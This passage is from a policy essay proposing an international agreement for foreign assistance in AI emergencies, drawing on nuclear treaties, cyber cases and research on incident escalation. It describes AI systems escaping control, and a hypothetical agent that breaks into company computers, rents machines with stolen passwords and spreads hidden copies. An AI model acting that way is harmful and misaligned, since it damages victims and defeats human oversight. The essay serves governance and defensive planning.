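Much of the rest of the Convention resembles the nuclear treaty. A state can ask another for help directly or through a UN coordinator, and the state it asks must promptly say whether it will help. The requesting state directs the work and can reject any part of an offer. The helpers get immunity from arrest and legal process and exemption from taxes, but only as far as the requesting state's law permits. A state can also seek help from non-state organisations that provide telecommunications for disaster relief, whose role the Convention sets out much more formally than the nuclear treaty does.

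The Convention came into force in January 2005, after more than six years, and only about fifty states have joined. Documented requests under it are hard to find. UN agencies and charities regularly bring communications equipment into disaster zones, but they can usually arrange this through other agreements or a quick decision by the host country. The Convention might have helped where officials delayed equipment, but it doesn't bind countries that haven't joined, and members can still rely on the phrase "when possible".

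It also wasn't written for cyberattacks. A very destructive attack on a country's telephone network might meet its definition of a disaster, but removing an intruder from a finance ministry probably wouldn't count as telecommunications help.

### Private firms and the fear of spying

Emergency help after cyberattacks shares mostly the simple parts of the nuclear system. Help starts with a request, the host decides who comes in, and the parties keep the details confidential. The UN has a list of contacts, and the EU has a broker and a deadline. There is no worldwide broker, register of teams open to any state that needs help, or standard set of legal protections.

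Companies have a much larger role after cyberattacks than in nuclear emergencies. They supply the whole Reserve, and one of them led the investigation in Albania. This is probably unavoidable, because companies employ many of the best specialists and own much of the software that needs repair.

The Reserve handles hired responders fairly well, but it is less useful when the response depends on the company whose product caused the problem. Its conflict-of-interest rule could keep an AI developer from investigating its own system, and the Reserve cannot make that developer hand over its records.

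The Reserve's rules on company ownership reflect a fear of intelligence gathering. EU funding rules can exclude firms under foreign control from cybersecurity projects. The Act relaxes these rules for the Reserve only if there is a real risk that European-owned firms can't supply what it needs, and if the security risk is proportionate to the benefit. Similar rules for AI emergencies would make it awkward to hire American or Chinese firms, even when they understood the AI system best.

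Such rules are only as effective as the checks on compliance. Eunews reported that in September 2026 the European Court of Auditors found that another EU cybersecurity body didn't verify what grant recipients reported about who owned the firms they passed money to. The finding concerns grants, so it doesn't show that the Reserve has the same weakness. The auditors also found that national security laws limited what member states could tell each other about attacks, even though these countries share a market and a parliament.

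Albania and Moldova let foreign officials deep into government networks despite the risk of spying, so that risk doesn't rule out this kind of help when a host trusts its helpers or fears its attacker more than it fears them. But Albania was a NATO ally of the United States, and Moldova was trying to join the EU. None of these cases involved a government opening its networks to a rival. A state without powerful partners might have to hire a company instead, if it could afford one and the company's home government didn't object.

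## What would an AI assistance agreement need to contain?

As of December 2026, no treaty seems to let a state request foreign help in an AI emergency the way the Assistance Convention does in a radiation emergency. Governments have agreed or proposed ways to warn each other, which is closer to the Notification Convention, and researchers have studied when an incident needs an international response. Negotiators would have to draft most of an AI assistance agreement from scratch. The clauses suggested below are inferred from the nuclear rules, the cyber cases and the incidents of 2026, and no government is known to have proposed them together.

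### Warnings between governments

The United States and China are setting up a channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the presidents' September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. But both governments announced the channel, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said its purpose was to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

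The channel only provides communication, since neither government has said it would send or accept help. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that AI agents found in its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, told the news agency AFP that much depends on whether the text defines an "incident" and on who is at each end of the channel.

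Governments may also have little information to send through the channel. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The Chinese government has wide powers over technology companies, but several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI, so an American official might not know which one to call.

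In the same week as the summit, 22 states signed a declaration on AI in New York. The declaration calls on states to report major security incidents to each other and to create an international body, according to DCNews, a Romanian site that relayed Politico's reporting. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, who launched the declaration with Norway's prime minister, would prefer a body like the IAEA within the United Nations but is open to other forms. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Poland had not signed.

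As reported, the declaration also provides for communication but not assistance. A body modelled on the IAEA could arrange assistance, as the IAEA does, but the signatories seem to have had the IAEA's monitoring role in mind.

### Proposals for a joint response

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists the Assistance Convention among the nuclear agreements that could offer lessons for AI. For emergencies, though, the report proposes that countries jointly suspend dangerous research, halt a model's deployment or freeze its funding. These measures could target a government that had not requested them, so they are closer to joint intervention than to assistance.

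A year later, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for AI risks, using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also found clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. It calls for both coordinated reporting and joint response, mainly so that what one country learns can help protect others.

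Research on loss of control comes closer to describing what an emergency team would do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to an AI system that operates outside anyone's control, and over which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, into two steps. *Containment* cuts the system off from what it needs, such as data centres, networks and electricity. *Threat neutralisation* then removes the danger before anyone restores the connections, because a hidden copy could otherwise start again.

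His measures have three levels of severity. At the lowest, people isolate particular systems. At the next, they may shut down networks and coordinate with other countries. At the highest, they may turn off power grids and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. He leaves the geopolitics aside, but says that dealing with a system entrenched in many countries would require either coordinating with other states or violating their sovereignty. An assistance agreement could arrange some of that coordination beforehand.

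Gruetzemacher also lists earlier preparedness work by RAND (an American research institute), Apollo Research (which studies dangerous AI behaviour) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank). His summaries describe plans, a playbook and an analysis of government gaps, but no team that a foreign government could call.

### When an incident needs an international response

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, have produced a detailed set of trigger criteria. They ask eight questions, roughly in this order:

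1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does it share a root cause with recent incidents, so that they should count together?
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and does this reach level four or five on a five-level scale?
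6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

If the answer to the third question is yes, an international response begins immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that there may be little time to act in such cases and that nobody can see the whole chain of events.

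Under the framework's criteria, an incident is escalated, prompts an alert or is discarded. Escalation requires countries to coordinate. An alert calls for sharing information or for "capacity support", the closest the framework comes to assistance. The criteria determine when to respond, but an agreement would still be needed to set out who sends help and on what terms.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to neither. The criteria worked well for a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign that used AI, because it was a distinct event with an identifiable cause. They worked less well for harm that builds up over many small events, such as psychological harm to chatbot users. That weakness matters less here, because a team that isolates machines couldn't do much about slow psychological harm.

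### The clauses in brief

The table compares the nuclear rules with an AI version. "Missing" means the Assistance Convention has no suitable rule. The right-hand column is inference.

| Clause | Nuclear rule | Change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Kept | A reasonable suspicion is enough |
| Contact points | Changed | Reply within hours |
| Coordinating body | Kept | Someone has to create or choose one |
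| Register of teams | Changed | More frequent updates and checks |
| Companies as helpers | Changed | Home states require developers to cooperate |
| Direction of remote work | Missing | The host directs it and can cut access |
| Consent in advance | Missing | Standing consent for low-risk tasks |
| Computer-misuse and data-protection law | Changed | Authorisation that all parties recognise |
| Trade and state secrets | Changed | Technical limits as well as promises |
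| Evidence | Missing | Copy first, unless the delay is dangerous |
| Costs | Kept | Agree prices beforehand |
| Wrongful shutdown | Changed | Cover losses outside the host's territory |
| Termination | Changed | The host can cut access at once |
| Exercises | Changed | Compulsory and partly unannounced |

### Asking for help

Nuclear assistance arrangements let a state ask for help before it knows what is wrong, and an AI assistance agreement should do the same. Officials should be able to request help as soon as they have reason to suspect that an AI system is involved, because they may first need help finding out whether they are right.

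The framework's eight questions would be a poor test of whether a government may request assistance. The first is whether AI helped cause the incident, and a government without specialists may be unable to answer it. The questions would be more useful to a broker deciding where to send two available teams when five governments have requested help. They could also help a developer's government decide when to warn other countries.

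A severity threshold would cause further arguments. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Gomez and colleagues. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese emergency guidelines for generative AI use four levels of severity. An attack that closed a small country's only port might fall below the Californian threshold and still be more than the country's government could handle.

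A low threshold would lead to some false alarms, where the problem turns out to be an ordinary virus or a badly configured server. A telephone call could probably filter out many of these. Investigating the rest would be acceptable, much like sending someone with a radiation detector to check a rumour.

Each party would need two contacts who are always available: a technical officer who can receive files, and an official who can authorise foreign access. The Convention's duty to answer "promptly" should become a deadline, perhaps four hours, though a party could still refuse the request. Since fewer than half of the nuclear contact points confirmed the IAEA's test message in 2024, the broker should also have a second number to call.

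The coordinating body could be small. It would need a desk that is always staffed, the register of teams and a set of standard terms. States could give this job to an existing UN office, a regional agency or a group of national AI safety institutes. The IAEA both coordinates assistance and carries out inspections, but for AI it would be better to keep the coordinating body separate from any body that inspects companies, at least at first. A government might hesitate to call if it thought the people answering would later inspect its data centres.

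### Who comes

RANET's register is a good model, but its entries can be two years old. A team that knew the leading AI systems two years ago might be of limited use with today's. Parties could renew their entries every six months and state which kinds of systems their people have worked on, whether they can work remotely and how soon they can start. RANET's reviews are voluntary, so the AI register should require each team to show its skills in an exercise.

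Governments may not have many people to register. According to Lee and Hedlin, American developers released 59 notable AI models last year and British developers released one. But the US government's main AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, so the country with the most developers may not have the largest public team to lend.

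Companies would have to fill much of the gap, and the agreement should treat a hired responder differently from the developer of the failing system. A responder could join the register after a check for conflicts of interest, as in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. The developer would mainly provide information. The agreement should require it to preserve its records, identify the system if it can, stop any copies it controls and answer the team's questions, but it shouldn't lead the investigation.

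An assistance agreement binds countries, so each party would have to put these duties into its own law. This is probably the most valuable change to the nuclear rules and the hardest to obtain. Existing reporting rules are a start. According to Zhang and colleagues, California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. But these reports go to state governments, and they help other countries only if someone passes them on.

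### Working inside another country's computers

The Convention has no default rule for who directs most work done from abroad. An AI assistance agreement could state that the host directs all work on systems in its territory, wherever the helper is. The helper's team leader would still supervise the analysts. The host should route the analysts' access through a machine it controls, record each command and be able to disconnect them immediately.

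Consent in advance would be the largest departure from the nuclear treaty. The Convention only permits states to make such arrangements, and RANET has them negotiate a plan for every field mission. Parties to an AI assistance agreement could instead sort tasks by how much damage a mistake could do:

- **Standing consent** would cover advice, lists of addresses that an attacker is using, and the analysis of logs that the host has copied.
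- **A duty officer's approval** would allow helpers to look at live systems without changing anything.
- **A decision by a senior authority**, each time, would be necessary before anyone disconnected important machines, deleted files or shut down a data centre.

Gruetzemacher's distinction between two kinds of incident supports a division like this. If a system gets out of control by accident, he recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" installed beforehand, much like a reactor's emergency shutdown. If a system is deliberately resisting, he recommends a planned series of stronger measures, each with its own authorisation. A government could reasonably agree in advance to a switch that suspends one customer's jobs, but it shouldn't do the same for a switch that lets foreigners shut down its banks.

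Standing consent also carries political risks. A new government may distrust a helper the old one chose, or two friendly states may fall out. Each party should therefore be able to suspend its consent for a particular helper at any time and to exclude military or intelligence systems from the start. But if a party excludes too many systems, the helpers may be unable to follow an intruder to where it is hiding.

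Helpers would also need protection from hacking laws. Article 8(2) gives nuclear helpers immunity in the host's courts, but a remote analyst could also face prosecution at home. Hacking laws usually punish unauthorised access, so a written authorisation that every party recognises might work better than immunity. It would name the people, systems and dates it covers. A helper who went beyond it would remain liable, which might appeal to some of the 40 states that have limited the nuclear treaty's protections.

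Data-protection law raises a similar problem, because the logs may contain patients' names or customers' messages. The parties' laws would have to allow the transfer for this purpose, require helpers to remove personal details where they can, and set a date for deleting the rest.

None of this would cover a server in a country that hadn't joined the agreement, so a team that traced the problem to such a server would have to stop and ask. If the server was in another country that had joined, that country's contact point should answer the team as quickly as it would answer a request for help.

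### Secrets and evidence

Article 6 of the Convention protects confidential information by requiring that it be used only for the assistance. An AI assistance agreement should keep this rule and add practical limits. Analysts could work on the host's machines without being able to download files. If the team needed to examine a company's model, it could do so where the model was already stored, so nobody would have to send a copy of the weights abroad.

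The host would have secrets to protect too. The assisting team should tell the host about every weakness it found and promise not to use any of them. Nobody could fully check afterwards that the team had done so, so the choice of helper would matter as much as the wording of the agreement.

The nuclear treaty has no clause on evidence. An AI agreement could set a default of copying logs and disks before wiping or switching off a machine, unless the delay would put people at risk. It should also specify who keeps the copies and who may see them. Other victims may need the technical details within hours, while names and business records can stay with the host. A court might want the originals years later, so someone would have to record who had handled them.

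### Costs and wrongful shutdowns

The nuclear rule on costs would mostly work for AI emergencies, but helpers should register their prices beforehand to avoid negotiating fees during an intrusion. The terms should also cover computing time, since searching a developer's records can cost far more than two analysts' salaries. Poorer states might need a common fund to pay for help.

Liability would need more work. Suppose a team advises the host to shut down a data centre, but the AI system turns out to have been somewhere else. The data centre may have customers in thirty countries, but Article 10(2) requires the host to cover claims only for damage on its own territory. This gap is minor when the damage is a contaminated street, but it could leave most of the losses from a shutdown outside the rule.

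The host could be liable for losses from a shutdown it ordered, wherever they occurred, up to a fixed limit. Helpers would be protected from liability unless they caused the harm deliberately. If a helper was grossly negligent, the host could pay first and recover the money later, as Sweden reserves the right to do under the nuclear treaty. Whoever ran the uncontrolled system should reimburse the host if they can be identified.

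A limit on compensation would leave some innocent customers without full compensation, but without a limit, a small state might let a dangerous system run because it couldn't afford to pay for a mistaken shutdown. The agreement could also protect a decision that was reasonable given the information available at the time, even if it later proved mistaken.

### Ending the mission and practising for it

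Under the Convention, either side can request an end to the assistance in writing, after consultations. In an AI emergency, the host should be able to cut off the helpers' access first and consult afterwards, because it may suspect that an intruder has stolen their passwords. The helpers should also be free to leave, but they would need to hand over any controls they had put in place because, according to Gruetzemacher, lifting containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started.

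The nuclear exercises are voluntary, but an AI assistance agreement could require each party to take part in one a year and to answer unannounced test calls. Some exercises should start with misleading evidence and no known cause, so that participants have to identify the AI system responsible, which is the hardest part. The lawyers who approve access should take part too, since they may cause more delay than the engineers.

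### An uncontrolled system in a foreign-owned data centre

To see how much difference the changes could make, suppose a small country has a four-person computer emergency team and no AI specialists. A foreign company owns the only large data centre there and rents machines to customers around the world. One customer, a start-up in a third country, has lost control of an AI agent. The agent is breaking into local companies' computers and using stolen passwords to rent more machines.

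Technicians at the port take three weeks to connect its failures to traffic from the data centre. At nine on Monday morning, the government asks for help. It doesn't know who the customer is or whether an AI system is involved. It could cut power to the data centre, but a hospital keeps its patient records there.

Suppose first that the nuclear rules apply unchanged, with a broker like the IAEA and a register of AI teams. The request is valid despite the missing information, and a foreign specialist can give advice by telephone on Monday. If everything moves at the pace of RANET's worked example, all parties sign the plan by Tuesday and it takes effect on Wednesday, when the analysts abroad start work. The field team starts on Sunday. The data centre's owner has no duty to help the foreign team, and its lawyers take until Friday to release the customer's name.

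Under the altered rules, the analysts have standing consent to read copied logs, so they begin on Monday afternoon. The owner, as its home state requires, preserves records and identifies the customer on Tuesday morning. The start-up confirms that it has lost control of its agent, and the government disconnects the rented machines that afternoon. Two specialists arrive on Thursday to copy the disks.

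| Step | Unaltered rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians notice the problem | After three weeks | After three weeks |
| Specialist gives telephone advice | Monday | Monday |
| Analysts abroad read the logs | Wednesday | Monday |
| Owner identifies the customer | Friday | Tuesday |
| Government disconnects the machines | Friday | Tuesday |
| Field team starts work | Sunday | Thursday |
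| Search for copies elsewhere ends | After several weeks | After several weeks |

Apart from the RANET dates, these times are guesses, but the pattern seems plausible. The altered rules save two days on the logs because the parties agreed the terms beforehand, and three days on disconnecting the machines because the owner has a legal duty to cooperate. If the owner's home state hadn't joined, the government might still be waiting on Friday.

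The altered rules don't shorten the three weeks before anyone noticed, when the agent probably did most of its damage. They also don't make the decision about the hospital easier, because a minister still has to judge whether disconnecting the machines that hold its records is worth the risk to patients, even if the specialists can explain which machines those are. The search for copies elsewhere remains slow because the start-up may not know how many its agent made.

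Suppose the machines also ran the appointment system of a clinic in a neighbouring country, and the clinic loses a week of bookings. Under the original rules, the clinic could sue the helpers, and the host wouldn't have to cover the claim. Under the altered rules, the host would pay up to the limit and then try to recover the money from the start-up, which may well be bankrupt by then.

### Would the helpers spy?

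Some confidential information would probably still leak. Recording sessions and banning downloads would make it harder to steal files, but would do little about what an engineer remembers once she is home.

A host can reduce the risk by choosing who helps. It could ask a distant country with no interest in its affairs, or a team from several countries whose members would notice each other's behaviour. It could also give the team only copies of its logs. Some hosts will reasonably accept more risk because an intruder is already reading their files and the helpers, unlike the intruder, have a reputation to protect.

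These safeguards are unlikely to be enough for rival powers, so their part of the agreement could be limited to help that doesn't require anyone to open a network.

### Would rivals take part?

The United States and China may well refuse to join. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement after the talks included this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

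An assistance agreement requires much less than arms control because it doesn't limit what anyone may build. The United States and China also have some interest in handling incidents together. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a report from the Chinese state news agency that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks. Their incident channel could carry a request for help as easily as a warning, if both governments wanted it to.

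Other states don't need to wait for them. The Assistance Convention took effect with only a few parties, and the 22 signatories of the New York declaration would be a natural group to start with. They could share analysts, agree on terms for remote access and run exercises.

The absence of the United States would still weaken an AI agreement more than the absence of one large country would weaken RANET. Many of the most important developers are American, and only their own government could easily require them to cooperate with a foreign team. The countries that did join could make cooperation a condition of selling AI services in their markets, or ask companies for written promises. A promise would be weaker than a law, but it would at least give officials a contact at the company.

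### Would the states in most trouble notice, and ask?

This objection is the hardest to answer, because assistance begins with a request, and someone has to notice a problem before making one. Gomez and Machado found that the information needed to recognise an incident is often scattered. A developer may know that someone has stolen its model but not what the thief does with it, while a victim may see only the damage and not the model behind it. Some state influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and only intelligence services and journalists discovered them.

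States negotiated the nuclear notification and assistance treaties as a pair in 1986, and an AI assistance agreement would probably also need a separate duty to warn alongside it. A government that receives a developer's incident report should have to pass it on to any state that may be affected, along with an offer of help. The broker could also offer its services without waiting for a request, as the IAEA does after large earthquakes.

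Other changes would make it easier for governments to ask for help. The low threshold means officials don't have to declare a disaster. Remote help is less conspicuous than a foreign team arriving at the airport, and confidentiality would let a government deal with the problem before explaining it to voters. But if copies of the system may be attacking other countries, the host should have to let the broker share the technical warning without naming the country.

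Some governments would still say nothing, out of pride, fear of foreign agencies or fear for their contracts with the data centre's owner. Standing consent wouldn't change this, because they could withdraw it. Other countries couldn't then send a team, but they could protect their own networks and press the company to stop the system.
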